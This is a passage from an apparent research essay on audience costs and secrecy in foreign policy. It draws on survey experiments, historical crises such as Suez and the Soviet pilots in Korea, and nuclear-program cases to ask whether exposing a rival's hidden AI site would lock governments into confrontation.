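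People may also punish a leader because they believe the leader is incompetent. According to *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019), this belief accounts for the larger part of the audience cost, and the stories in earlier surveys did not separate the possible motives. A companion post, Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), adds that people dislike inconsistent politicians whatever the subject. A survey story about such a politician therefore draws disapproval that may have nothing to do with the country's reputation abroad.

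The other experiments give conflicting evidence about why people disapprove. In Tomz's survey, 72 percent gave the president's "saying one thing and doing another" as the reason for their disapproval. Levy and colleagues point out that the figure drops to 61 percent without the people who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation. Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that judgments of competence figure prominently. Levy and colleagues found that competence had only a limited and uneven effect, and that people worried more about whether other countries would believe American threats and promises in future. People often can't explain their own reactions well, so the reasons they give don't settle why they disapprove.

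The incompetence explanation is more worrying for a leader who exposes a program. Suppose a leader shows the nation photographs of a hidden site and promises nothing, and a year later the site is twice as big. The leader has been consistent, but voters may still conclude that the broadcast warned the rival and that nobody in the government had planned what to do next.

### Excuses and half measures

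Leaders seldom back down without giving a reason. Levendusky and Horowitz presented some people with a president who dropped a threat after receiving new information. Approval was 39 percent, against 33 percent for a president who never got involved, a difference that could be due to chance. Levy and colleagues got a stronger result when the president cited new intelligence suggesting that intervention was not in the national interest, and military experts agreed. This excuse raised approval of the retreating president from 29 to 65 percent, 14 points higher than for a president who had stayed out from the start. In a follow-up survey, they tested the intelligence and the experts' agreement separately and found that either one reduced the penalty for backing down, the intelligence slightly more.

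An excuse based on intelligence is awkward for a discloser, because the original broadcast also relied on intelligence. A leader who says the site is less dangerous than it looked will have to explain why the site was worth a television address. The survey also presented the new information as fact and the experts as unanimous, whereas a real opposition party would find its own experts. So 65 percent is probably close to the most an excuse can achieve. But an honest change of mind is quite plausible with an AI site, since outsiders can't see what the chips are doing and the first estimate could easily be wrong.

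A president who backs down can also reduce the audience cost with a vaguer justification, such as saying that the retreat was in America's interest. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) reports an experiment from the 2016 presidential transition in which the president who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. This justification reduced the cost for both Trump and Obama, and even Democrats accepted it from Trump.

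Leaders can also do something milder than they threatened, such as imposing sanctions after threatening force. Earlier experiments had mostly looked at presidents who made a threat and then did nothing. In *Backing up, not backing down* (2019), Lin-Greenberg found that substituting a milder action can reduce the audience cost. This is probably the most useful result on threats for a discloser, which will nearly always have some mild response available, such as sanctions, limits on chip exports, or a call for inspections. Since any of these steps counts as acting, the inaction cost may push a government toward a mild response well short of a strike.

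Voters have to notice the response, however. Secretly sabotaging the site might damage the rival's program more than any sanction, but voters who don't know about the sabotage will think the government is idle. A leader who exposes a program and then acts against it covertly could lose as much public support as one who does nothing, while running most of the risks of acting.

### Secrets that come out

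The experiments closest to the exposure of a secret program concern satellite photographs. *Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos 2021) tested how Americans respond when commercial satellite images reveal activities that governments have not acknowledged or bear on what a government has claimed. The images shifted opinion and, depending on what they showed, strengthened or weakened the effect of the government's own statements.

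If a private company confirms the evidence of a leader who exposes a rival's program, the leader should therefore find it easier to convince people and harder to drop the matter afterwards. If the company's images seem to contradict the official account, the public has less reason to demand action, but the leader has to deal with the embarrassment.

Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos applied their findings to China in an essay for Good Authority, a site where political scientists write about current events. In 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists used commercial satellite images to find more than 100 suspected nuclear missile silos under construction in western China. US Strategic Command, which runs America's nuclear arsenal, then all but confirmed the discovery on Twitter. It had probably known about the silos long before. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest that Washington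 may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid domestic pressure to escalate an already tense relationship. Both reasons fit the facts equally well, because once the images were public, Strategic Command could confirm the silos without revealing how it knew, and any domestic pressure had already arrived. The essay also notes that satellite images can mobilize the public against confrontation as well as for it.

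Fewer studies have tested the concealment cost directly. The best evidence comes from *Why So Secretive?* (Myrick 2020), which reports three experiments with about 1,000 American adults each. Participants read about a repressive dictator or a civil war about to spill across a border. In each scenario, the American government decided to intervene, for example by sending rebels money and weapons or by sending a small military force. In some versions the government informed the public, and in others it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the decision on a seven-point scale, then learned whether the operation had succeeded and rated the decision again.

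In the first experiment, secrecy lowered approval by 0.6 points before people knew the outcome and by less than 0.2 points afterward, when success raised approval by 1.2 points. The second experiment added polls showing that more than 80 percent of the public opposed interfering. This made the operation less popular, but Myrick found no sign that it made people mind the secrecy more. In the third, the government kept the operation secret even though military experts had agreed that secrecy would not affect the outcome. Secrecy then lowered approval by 0.9 points at first and by more than 0.5 points once people knew the outcome.

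Myrick studied governments that hide their own operations, whereas a concealment cost falls on a government that hides what it knows about a rival's, but the reasons for secrecy are similar. A government that keeps quiet about a rival's site to protect an agent resembles the government in the first experiment, and one that keeps quiet to avoid an awkward debate resembles the government in the third. If the comparison holds, voters would forgive protecting an agent quite easily and avoiding a debate less easily. They would care far more about what happened in the meantime, so a leader who kept the secret while the rival's program grew into a crisis would lose more support over the crisis than over the secrecy.

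This weakens the case for exposing a program merely to avoid a later scandal. But Myrick's respondents learned about the secrecy from one neutral sentence, not from weeks of headlines, leaked memos and hearings, which would probably increase the penalty for concealment beyond 0.2 or even 0.9 points.

Myrick's results also raise a doubt about the experiments on threats. Levy and colleagues asked people to judge a leader before the outcome of the crisis could be known, and Myrick found that people revise such judgments substantially when they learn the outcome. A leader who exposes a site and then does nothing may be unpopular in the first month but safe a year later if the site has caused no harm. If it has caused harm, the leader's restraint will look much worse than it did at the time.

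Official exposure may also affect the demand for retaliation by removing doubt. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, studied American attitudes to cyberattacks and conventional attacks and found that people were less willing to support retaliation when the attack was covert. If uncertainty about who was responsible holds people back, a government that names the culprit takes away a reason for restraint. There is little doubt about who owns a hidden AI site on a rival's own territory. Its purpose is less certain, and an official statement could make people more confident about that purpose than the evidence justifies.

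### The rival's public

An exposure locks in both governments only if the rival's leader also finds it harder to give way. Several experiments in China bear on this, although they deal with territorial and military disputes. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force. Leaders who never face a competitive election can therefore incur something like an audience cost. But citizens also approved of bluster (vague tough talk with nothing behind it), and they were happier with restraint if the government justified it by pointing to future success.

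A rival whose hidden site has been publicly exposed could take advantage of this. Its government could denounce the photographs as slander, tell its citizens that the nation will lead the world in AI, and quietly move the chips out. It would look defiant at home while doing what the discloser wanted. It would lose this option if it swore in public never to close the site, or threatened a specific retaliation and then failed to carry it out.

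Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked people in China about a confrontation with Japan over disputed islands. They found that the government could reduce disapproval of a retreat by justifying it in certain ways, such as appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation. Because people feel strongly about territory, retreat should be easier still over a building that most of them had never heard of. But if the government has spent years telling people that AI is the measure of national greatness, closing a site on foreign orders may feel much like giving up an island.

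Research on provocation is less reassuring. Dafoe and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, found evidence in China that provocative acts by other countries can raise public support for escalation. Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, attributes this effect to anger and concern for national honour, and says harsh rhetoric can also cause it. A televised accusation might therefore provoke the rival's public, particularly if the speaker appeared to take pleasure in it. The rival's leader would then face pressure to be tough without having promised anything, much as the discloser's leader does when the inaction cost is high.

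One of Cho's examples also shows that a leader can recover from this. In 2017 Donald Trump called Kim Jong-un "Little Rocket Man" and Kim called Trump a "mentally deranged U.S. dotard", and many people feared a war. The two met for talks the following year. Kim controlled his country's press more tightly than almost any other leader, so the case is weak evidence about rivals with a freer press.

The discloser has some influence over how hard it is for the rival to retreat. Quek's *Untying Hands* identifies three ways a state can lower its opponent's cost of backing down: counterthreat, reassurance and normative framing, which presents the concession as the right thing to do. Quek's experiments found that these methods can reduce both the public's disapproval and the perceived damage to the country's reputation. A discloser could combine the photographs with an assurance that it will lift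 sanctions once the site closes, or ask for inspections under rules it accepts for its own sites. The rival's government could then present its compliance as responsible behaviour.

The rival can use the same methods. If it responded to the broadcast by inviting a few inspectors, the discloser's leader could declare a success and drop the subject, even if the inspectors learned very little. A counterthreat might work too, perhaps because voters who realise how much a fight would harm them are more willing to let their leader avoid it. These possibilities are reasons not to treat either side's audience cost as fixed from the day of the exposure.

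### An experiment on exposure itself

None of these experiments compares a leader who reveals a rival's secret program with one who knows about it and keeps quiet. Such a comparison would measure the inaction cost much more directly than any study of threats. It could use the same basic method, with an invented story about a hidden AI site that is still running a year after its discovery. In every version, the government would take no action against the site.

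| Version | What people read |
|---|---|
| Silence | Ordinary news about the rival, with no mention of the site |
| Leak | A newspaper reveals the site, and the president learns of it the same day |
| Concealment | A newspaper reveals the site and reports that the president had known for two years |
| Facts only | The president reveals the site and promises nothing |
| Facts and a demand | The president reveals the site and says that it must close |

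The silent version is the difficult one to write because telling people that the president knew of a site and said nothing reveals the site to them, which actual silence would not do. So the people in this group must not hear of the site at all. They would rate how the president was handling relations with the rival, and everyone else would answer the same question.

The gap between "silence" and "facts only" would measure the audience cost of exposing a program and then doing nothing. The gap between "silence" and "leak" would show how much of that cost the leader would have faced anyway if the secret had come out another way. Comparing "facts only" with "facts and a demand" would isolate the inconsistency cost, and comparing "leak" with "concealment" would isolate the concealment cost.

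Before describing what happened next, researchers could also ask the "facts only" group whether the president had promised to stop the program. The answers would show how far the findings on broken threats apply to exposure.

With approval near 50 percent, a survey would need nearly 1,600 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap. A survey with groups of 370, like those of Levy and colleagues, would reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. Five versions would therefore take about 8,000 people, and more if some of them read that the government had imposed sanctions or that the site had turned out to be harmless. Questioning the same people again after a few months would also be worthwhile, because a leader can wait out anger that fades quickly.

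A matching survey in the rival's country would ask people to rate their own government for closing a site after either a private warning that later became known or a foreign leader's broadcast. The difference in ratings would measure how much harder publicity makes it to concede. Such a survey may be impossible in the countries where it matters most, since a government that denies having a site is unlikely to let foreign academics ask its citizens about closing it.

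## Statistical and historical tests of audience costs

A survey tells respondents directly that a leader broke a threat. In a real crisis, voters have other things to think about, and the leader gives them reasons to see the decision as something other than a retreat. If voters in real crises seldom punish leaders for dropping an explicit threat, a leader who exposes a secret program without threatening anyone should face little risk from being accused of inconsistency.

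### Threats that came to nothing

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They coded the 54 crises involving the United States by how clear the threat was, whether a show of force came with it and how the crisis ended. They then chose the cases from any democracy that looked most favourable to the theory and studied them through polls, newspapers and speeches. They found no clear example of what would have been the best evidence, a public that opposed military action before the threat and then punished the leader for not carrying it out.

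In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France failed to follow through on an unusually blunt threat. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalized the Suez Canal in July. At the end of October, Britain and France gave Egypt 12 hours to pull its troops back and let British and French forces occupy positions along the canal. When Egypt refused, they bombed its airfields and landed a small force at the canal's northern end. They stopped on 6 November, after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

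Neither the British nor the French government suffered much for accepting a cease-fire in the Suez crisis of 1956. In September, 49 percent of Britons had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 percent had supported it. After the cease-fire, 53 percent agreed with Prime Minister Anthony Eden's handling of the crisis. His critics mostly complained that he had got Britain into the crisis and had lied to Parliament about colluding with Israel. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, perhaps with some pressure from Conservative hawks, but his party won a bigger majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29 percent before the crisis to 39 percent the following March.

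One could object that Britain and France did act over Suez, if feebly. Snyder and Borghard answer with Tomz's finding that a leader who uses some force before backing down faces higher audience costs. But Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest that substituting a milder action reduces those costs, so Suez is a somewhat less clear test than it appears.

President Jimmy Carter lost public support over the American diplomats whom Iranian students took hostage in November 1979, but probably not because he broke his word. At first, 65 percent of Americans opposed even a rescue attempt, and Carter's approval rating nearly doubled to 61 percent. By January, 58 percent thought he should have taken stronger action. He did not publicly threaten force to free the hostages until April 1980. A rescue mission failed a week later, no other military action followed, and by June 74 percent rated his handling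 of the crisis negatively. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions had not matched his threats, although no pollster had asked about that.

Carter therefore faced an inaction cost for months before he made the threat he later failed to carry out. The public would feel much less strongly about a hidden building full of chips than about captive diplomats. Even in 1980, during the hostage crisis, only 8 percent of voters said it was the main influence on their choice in the election.

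### Loopholes

Leaders rarely make threats as blunt as the one over Suez. Snyder and Borghard draw on a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader to anything new. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always resolved to fight. Other leaders were vague about when, where and how they would respond. A leader who wants to retreat can then say that the warning did not cover what the rival did, or that a minor measure has already fulfilled it.

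In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. After American intelligence found the missiles, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara pointed out in private that the warning hadn't specified how the United States would respond: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" McNamara thought that close surveillance, a naval blockade and a more explicit warning might be enough. Kennedy was less comfortable. He half-joked that he should have said in September that the United States didn't care, but added that doing nothing after such a warning would increase the risks.

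Snyder and Borghard consider Kennedy's threat a minor part of the pressure on him, because 70 percent of Americans already wanted tougher action against Cuba before they heard about the missiles. Their reading is reasonable, but when voters' wishes and a leader's threat push in the same direction, historians can't tell from the records how much each contributed. The threat's share could have been small, as they conclude, or quite large.

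### Governments that published their evidence

In two of the cases that Snyder and Borghard discuss, a government published what it had been saying in private, which is closer to exposing a secret program. In 1958, India discovered that China was building a road through disputed mountain territory and demanded in confidential letters that China withdraw. In September 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru released the correspondence, and the Indian public learned of the dispute for the first time. Parliament and the press were furious. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that if he gave up the territory he would no longer be prime minister. Both governments sent troops forward, and in October 1962 China attacked and routed the Indian army.

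The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow blamed the publication, arguing that it stirred up a nationalism that Nehru could no longer control. Snyder and Borghard argue instead that Indians were angry because they saw China as an aggressor, and that Nehru's consistency had little to do with it. They rely on the historian Neville Maxwell, who adds that Nehru wanted a hard line all along. Public interest had died down by the end of 1960, when Nehru decided to move troops into positions that threatened the Chinese road.

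Why the public was angry matters for the theory of audience costs, but less for a leader deciding whether to expose a program. If voters would have voted Nehru out for tolerating the road, publication narrowed his options whether or not he had promised anything. The timing is a stronger objection, because the public had lost interest by the time he took the decisive step and so did not push him into it. The memory of its anger may still have made a territorial compromise look too dangerous.

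In 1898, during a standoff with France at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, Britain's prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his stern letters to France. By then the British public was incensed, and cabinet hard-liners were pressing Salisbury, who was inclined to be more flexible. Observers at the time thought that publishing the letters left him no way to compromise, but it revealed pressure he was already under.

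### Costs that leaders avoid

The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 study of great-power crises. In a published reply, Slantchev lists Trachtenberg's main claims: leaders tend not to commit themselves, opponents ignore them when they do, and other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev objects that the idea that democracies generate higher audience costs is not part of the theory, so evidence against a democratic advantage does not refute it.

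Trachtenberg's choice of cases also limits what his study can show. According to the course notes *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, he chose crises that ended without war, so the sample excludes any crisis in which two governments locked each other in and then fought.

Kenneth Schultz raised a more general problem in 2001. Leaders who would lose the most support by backing down from a threat have the most reason not to bluff, so the audience costs that historians can observe are mostly small. As an invented example, suppose 100 leaders are tempted to bluff. Fifty would lose 20 points of approval if they backed down and fifty would lose 2, an average of 11. Because the first group has more to lose, only 2 of them bluff and have to back down, compared with 20 of the second group. A historian who studied those 22 cases would find an average loss of less than 4 points and might conclude that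 audience costs hardly matter.

Snyder and Borghard reply that a threat can work through audience costs only if the leader runs some risk of incurring them, and that some leaders do fail to carry out their threats. Schultz's problem applies only partly to Suez, because Eden had meant to go through with the operation and stopped under American financial pressure, rather than planning a retreat that he knew would bring him little punishment. But he might have held out longer if he had expected voters to punish him for stopping.

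Historians can also look for leaders who worried about audience costs in advance. In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu doubt that documents would show this worry. A leader who wrote down a plan to tie his own hands could undermine it, since voters who learned of the plan might not punish him for backing down. Other leaders may sense the danger without putting it into words. Kennedy's remarks survive because he secretly taped his meetings, and few leaders leave such a record.

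Schultz's selection problem also affects studies of exposure, because a government that expects its public to demand action it can't take will probably keep the rival's program secret. Ten exposures that led to no action and did the leader no political harm would not show that a government that has so far stayed silent could safely expose a program too.

Statistical models can estimate audience costs that no leader actually incurred, but they require stronger assumptions. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* (2015) uses a structural model, which assumes that governments are playing a particular crisis game and infers the costs that would explain their choices. It finds audience costs under various kinds of regime, but larger ones for democratic leaders. Some are so large that a leader might prefer war to concessions, which would be lock-in. The estimates depend on how accurate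 the assumed game is, because a leader who stood firm for a reason the game omits could look like one who feared the voters.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, who also use a structural model, found that democracies with an international rival have lower audience costs than other democracies, roughly the same as autocracies that have legal provisions for removing the leader, such as China. They suggest that voters may give leaders more leeway in disputes with rivals. Since governments mostly expose the programs of rivals, this is a reason to expect a democracy that exposes one to face a smaller inconsistency cost than the average democracy. Its inaction cost may not be lower, because voters who give a leader leeway against a rival may still want something done.

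### Democracies, dictatorships and their audiences

Researchers can also get around the selection problem by comparing whose threats succeed. If voters punish empty threats, rivals should take a democracy's threats more seriously, and several statistical studies found that they do. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (Downes and Sechser 2012) re-examined that evidence and found it weak, because the usual data sets contain few successful threats by democracies and many of the disputes in them involve no relevant threat.

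The coding of success is also a problem. One common measure is whether the target responded with military action of its own. By that standard, a government that ignores a warning and carries on is counted as having given way, just like one that complies. If a rival said nothing after an exposure and kept its AI site running, the exposure would count as a success for the discloser.

Audience costs also vary among democracies. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that voters become aware of foreign policy blunders only where there is both a robust opposition and an effective, widely used media. Where either is missing, leaders can drop threats with little fear of punishment. A televised exposure partly avoids this problem because the government itself tells voters about the danger. But the government will not later publicize its own failure to act, so voters will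 learn of that from the opposition or the press, if at all.

In a dictatorship, the people who can punish the leader are usually other members of the regime. Gartzke and Lupu cite Jessica Weeks's 2008 work on autocracies as a reason not to treat audience costs as purely democratic. Weeks argues that senior officials can punish a leader if they can organise against him without his security services stopping them, and if their own careers would survive his fall. They must also see backing down as worse than never having made the threat, and foreigners must be able to see that the leader is vulnerable. Single-party states often meet these conditions, but regimes in which the dictator personally controls the police and all senior appointments do not.

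The figures fit this account. In disputes from 1946 to 1999, after adjusting for differences such as military power and distance, targets responded with military action to about 27 percent of challenges from stable democracies. The rate was about the same for single-party states but 48 percent for personal dictatorships. These rates depend on the same crude measure of success, so they are only suggestive.

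Weeks's argument weakens the idea that publicity makes it harder for a rival to retreat. Senior officials would notice their leader backing down even without a free press, so they could punish a quiet closure of the site as well as a public one. If they are the audience that counts, a broadcast adds less to the rival's audience costs than it would in a democracy. A broadcast could still raise those costs if only a handful of officials knew about the site, because the rest would learn of the program and the foreign demand at the same time.

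### When there is no threat to break

An exposure that only describes a program is vaguer than even Kennedy's warning, so the inconsistency cost should be very low. Careful wording reduces the inaction cost much less. Snyder and Borghard found that publics care about the substance of a policy and about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat. This is reassuring for a leader who has bluffed over something voters never wanted to fight about, but a leader who shows an already hostile public that its rival is building something dangerous is in a position more like Carter's.

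Even real domestic pressure may give a discloser no coercive leverage, because rivals often misread that pressure. Nasser cancelled plans to go into hiding and fight as a guerrilla after he saw film of an antiwar rally in London, from which he learned more about British opinion than he had from Eden's ultimatum. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, seems to have expected Kennedy to keep quiet about any intelligence on the missiles until after the congressional elections in November 1962. He sent the missiles even though his foreign minister had warned him that they would cause a political explosion in the United States.

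## Archives: governments that detected a program and kept quiet

If exposing a secret program commits a government to act, some governments would presumably keep quiet to avoid that commitment, and their private papers should contain evidence of this motive. Archives are more likely to reveal this motive than leaders' attempts to tie their own hands, because, as Gartzke and Lupu noted, a leader could undermine such an attempt by writing it down. A leader who keeps quiet to stay free to choose can discuss that reason openly with advisers, as long as the papers stay classified.

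Governments may keep quiet for reasons other than fear of the voters. They may want to protect a source, discourage other countries from copying the program or spare an ally embarrassment. These motives can make it difficult to attribute a government's silence to fear of the voters.

### Soviet pilots over Korea

In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, the Soviet Union secretly moved MiG-15 jet fighters to Antung, a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Its pilots flew their first combat missions that November, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Soviet Pilots over MiG Alley*. The planes carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and the pilots had orders to use only Korean phrases on the radio. In combat they forgot, and American pilots heard them speaking Russian.

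Firmer evidence came on 29 March 1951, when the US Air Force's eavesdropping service reported conversations in excellent Russian between pilots and ground controllers in Korea. The exchanges were too urgent to be part of a training exercise. In the next day's intelligence summary, the CIA (1951) called this the first acceptable evidence that Soviet airmen were flying at least some of the enemy's planes. Its analysts expected the Soviet Union to do no more than protect Chinese and North Korean supply lines.

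During the Korean War, American intelligence agencies were soon describing a "de facto air war" with the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy notes that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part. The U.S. government did not announce this. A book review in The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that as late as 1983, the Air Force's history of the war implied that Chinese airmen had flown the enemy planes.

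Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff at the time, gave the most direct statement of a motive. He said that if Washington had started to disclose the facts, "the American public would demand retaliation", and the administration did not want a war with the Soviet Union. This describes the inaction cost, since Nitze expected the public to insist on a response even though Truman had made no promise about Soviet pilots.

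The quotation is hard to trace. Korean War Educator, a history website, includes it in an undated article that doesn't say when Nitze said it or to whom. It may come from *Secrets of the Korean War*, a 1993 *U.S. News & World Report* investigation that the political scientist Austin Carson lists among the references of *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), a study of the air war. Nitze was clearly speaking in retrospect, and former officials have some reason to remember a concealment as statesmanship.

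The historian Kathryn Weathersby also told American RadioWorks that Truman deliberately went along with the fiction that the pilots were Chinese to avoid an outcry at home. Her judgement is credible because she specialises in the Soviet role in the war, but it is still an interpretation made long afterwards. The CIA summary of March 1951 shows what Washington knew but does not discuss whether to make it public.

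Other motives explain the silence less well. The government could have made its case from what its own pilots had heard, without mentioning the intercepts. Publishing those would have taught Soviet pilots to watch what they said on the radio, and the CIA did not release the summary until 2010. The government had no ally to shield, and other countries were unlikely to copy the Soviet Union by sending an air force. It may have held back for fear that it could not disprove a Soviet denial, since Stalin had forbidden his pilots to fly where the enemy might capture them, but it kept quiet long after it had plenty of proof.

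The secret was never complete. According to Korean War Educator, an American reporter confirmed the pilots' presence in 1951. In September 1953, Lieutenant General S. E. Anderson, commander of the US Fifth Air Force, told reporters in Seoul that whole formations of Russian-flown MiGs had fought American jets. Papers Past's *SOVIET PILOTS IN KOREA*, a contemporary New Zealand newspaper item, calls this the first such report. No confrontation followed. The armistice was nearly two months old by then, so the report could no longer widen the war.

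That November, American officials were preparing for a United Nations debate on the mistreatment of prisoners. An internal letter shows that they were still holding back their evidence on Soviet troops "for rebuttal purposes". They seem to have been saving it to release if the Soviet delegates went too far, and it could serve that purpose only while it stayed unpublished.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

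Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) argues that Truman's government was not unusual in keeping Stalin's secret, and that rival powers did the same in Spain in the 1930s and later in Vietnam and Afghanistan. On this theory, governments that want to keep a war small face two dangers. Hawks at home may force them to answer every provocation, and the enemy may mistake a limited move for the start of a wider war.

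Secrecy reduces both dangers. Hawks cannot demand a response to an intervention they have not heard of. A government that sees its enemy hiding an intervention can infer that the enemy wants to keep the war limited, and by keeping quiet it signals that it wants the same. Carson calls this collusion, although the two sides seldom discuss it. The theory draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. In this comparison, rivals move their most dangerous clashes backstage, where only the other governments involved can see them.

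Exposure would therefore affect the rival even if neither leader feared punishment at home. A government that quietly tolerates a secret program for a year and then reveals it appears to have stopped caring whether the conflict spreads. The rival may then prepare for an attack that the government never intended.

Carson expects governments to collude in keeping a rival's secret when the risk of escalation is severe and when nobody else is revealing it. John Schuessler, reviewing Carson's book in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020), reports that the theory correctly explains both what governments did and why in 12 of the book's 16 interventions.

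Jessica Weeks doubts that silence is as safe for a democratic leader as Carson implies. His theory applies to conflicts in which the public already leans toward firmness. A leader who hides a rival's intervention and responds in secret, or not at all, will look passive to the hawkish public Carson worries about, and the news may leak. Carson concedes that such leaders look passive and says his book did not develop the point. He answers that leaders can pair a secret response with a visible one, as Lyndon Johnson did by fighting openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos. They can also brief hawkish legislators behind closed doors. A government that has found a hidden program could do the same. If the secret came out, briefed legislators who criticized the government would have to explain why they had also kept quiet.

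In the review, Weeks also asks why the other governments keep quiet. If a leader colludes only because everyone else is colluding, the theory has not explained how the silence starts. It also does not explain how long the silence will last once private companies can photograph the same sites.

Schuessler sees a tension in the argument, since major powers that all agree a great war would be a disaster should not find one so hard to avoid. He suspects that much of the restraint in these conflicts comes from their modest stakes, because powers fight in secret when they could accept losing. He would not expect the same restraint in a war over Taiwan. Carson replies that each side may retaliate in small steps that lead to a larger war nobody intended. That explains why leaders fear losing control, but it does not really answer the point about stakes. A government convinced that a rival's program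 would settle the balance of power could hardly accept losing.

Dan Reiter questions the evidence because governments that wanted secrecy at the time often want it afterwards, and conceal or destroy the records. The surviving records are thinnest for operations that were small, recent or run by authoritarian governments. The absence of any mention of public pressure in an archive is therefore weak evidence that nobody worried about it.

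### Violations that others might copy

In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that a government may keep quiet about a violation, even if it has no angry public to fear, because exposure could lead other states to break the same rule. In their three-state model, a violator breaks a shared rule, such as the ban on new nuclear arsenals. An enforcer with good intelligence detects this and decides whether to publicize it. If it does, the violator either stops or continues and is punished. A bystander, which knows only what the enforcer reveals, then decides whether to break the rule too. It might do so because it fears the violator's new weapons, or because it concludes that the consequences of breaking the rule are milder than it had thought.

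Suppose the enforcer values each law-abiding state at 10 and loses 1 by hiding a violation. (The numbers are invented.) If publicity would make the violator stop, the enforcer publishes and gets 20. If the violator would carry on and the bystander would copy it, the enforcer hides the violation, because hiding keeps the bystander in line and yields 9, while publishing yields 0. If the violator would carry on but the bystander would obey the rule regardless, the enforcer publishes even though it cannot stop the violation, because publishing yields 10 and hiding yields 9.

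The bystander knows that enforcers sometimes hide things. Suppose obeying the rule leaves it better off by 1 if its neighbour is innocent and worse off by 2 if its neighbour is secretly arming. It will then keep obeying as long as it puts the chance of a hidden program below one in three. Concealment can therefore stop working over time. As the bystander picks up hints from elsewhere, it is less reassured by the enforcer's silence, and it may eventually arm itself although nobody has announced anything.

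Carnegie and Carson tested the model on 13 cases of countries pursuing nuclear weapons, using declassified American documents to establish what officials in Washington expected.

| Did Washington expect the country to stop? | Did it expect others to copy? | What the model predicts | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Makes no difference | Publicize | Algeria, Iraq after 1990, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan |
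| No | Unlikely | Publicize | Argentina, Brazil |
| No | Likely | Hide | India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

Washington did what the model predicts in all 13 cases. This perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same two scholars judged both what officials expected and what they then did, often from the same documents. Some cases also changed over time. In 1977 the United States and its allies threatened to break off relations with South Africa if it tested a nuclear device, and Washington publicly took credit when the test did not go ahead. Carnegie and Carson count the case as a concealment because of later events.

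"Publicize" here covers not only public exposure but also passing intelligence privately to other governments and giving newspapers unattributed briefings. American officials did not want to criticise South Korea or Taiwan openly, so they relied on leaks and private threats, and both governments suspended their programs in 1976. Taiwan later resumed its work and abandoned it again in 1988, after the United States presented it with the evidence. These cases are better evidence that quiet pressure works than that showing photographs on television does.

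The enforcer in the model has no voters, so it faces no inaction cost for publicizing a program and then failing to stop it. Suppose it did face one, equal to 3. If the bystander would not copy the violator, the enforcer would get 7 from publicizing the program and 9 from hiding it, so it would hide it. Without the inaction cost, it would get 10 from publicizing the program and would do so. Fear of an inaction cost and fear of imitation therefore lead to different choices when Washington cannot stop a program and nobody would copy it. Argentina and Brazil had such programs, and Washington publicized both. This suggests that the inaction cost was small, but it would have been small in these cases anyway, since few Americans were going to demand action over an Argentine enrichment plant.

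Carnegie and Carson also considered whether officials, to avoid looking weak, hid programs they could not reverse. They found little or no discussion of this motive in the documents. Even allowing for Reiter's warning about archives, this counts against the idea that fear of audience costs kept these five programs secret. But none of the five belonged to a rival that Americans feared as much as they feared the Soviet Union in 1951.

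The documents show more concern about how the other government would react. American intelligence analysts thought that further intimidation might provoke South Africa into a nuclear test to prove it could not be bullied. Argentina and Brazil met American pressure in the late 1970s with nationalist defiance, and by some accounts the publicity led Argentina to expand its nuclear work. In these cases public pressure seems to have made it harder for the other governments to give way, though it did not push Washington toward using force.

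Iraq's case shows that publicity can follow a change in policy rather than new intelligence. American intelligence saw signs of a revived nuclear program in 1985 and by late 1989 had concluded that Iraq was aggressively pursuing a weapon. Officials who wanted more trade with Baghdad did not raise this publicly or with the Iraqis. In July 1990, as Iraqi troops massed on Kuwait's border and Washington's view of Iraq changed, an internal memo proposed using "public diplomacy" to expose the foreign firms helping the program.

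### Israel in 1969

By 1969, the United States had concluded that Israel possessed a nuclear weapon. It had tried to stop the program by offering military aid and security guarantees and by threatening to reduce its support, but failed. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought that no Israeli prime minister could give up the weapons and that Washington could not force one to. When Prime Minister Golda Meir visited in September, she and Nixon reached an understanding that Israel would neither test nor announce its weapons. Nixon probably promised not to press Israel to disarm.

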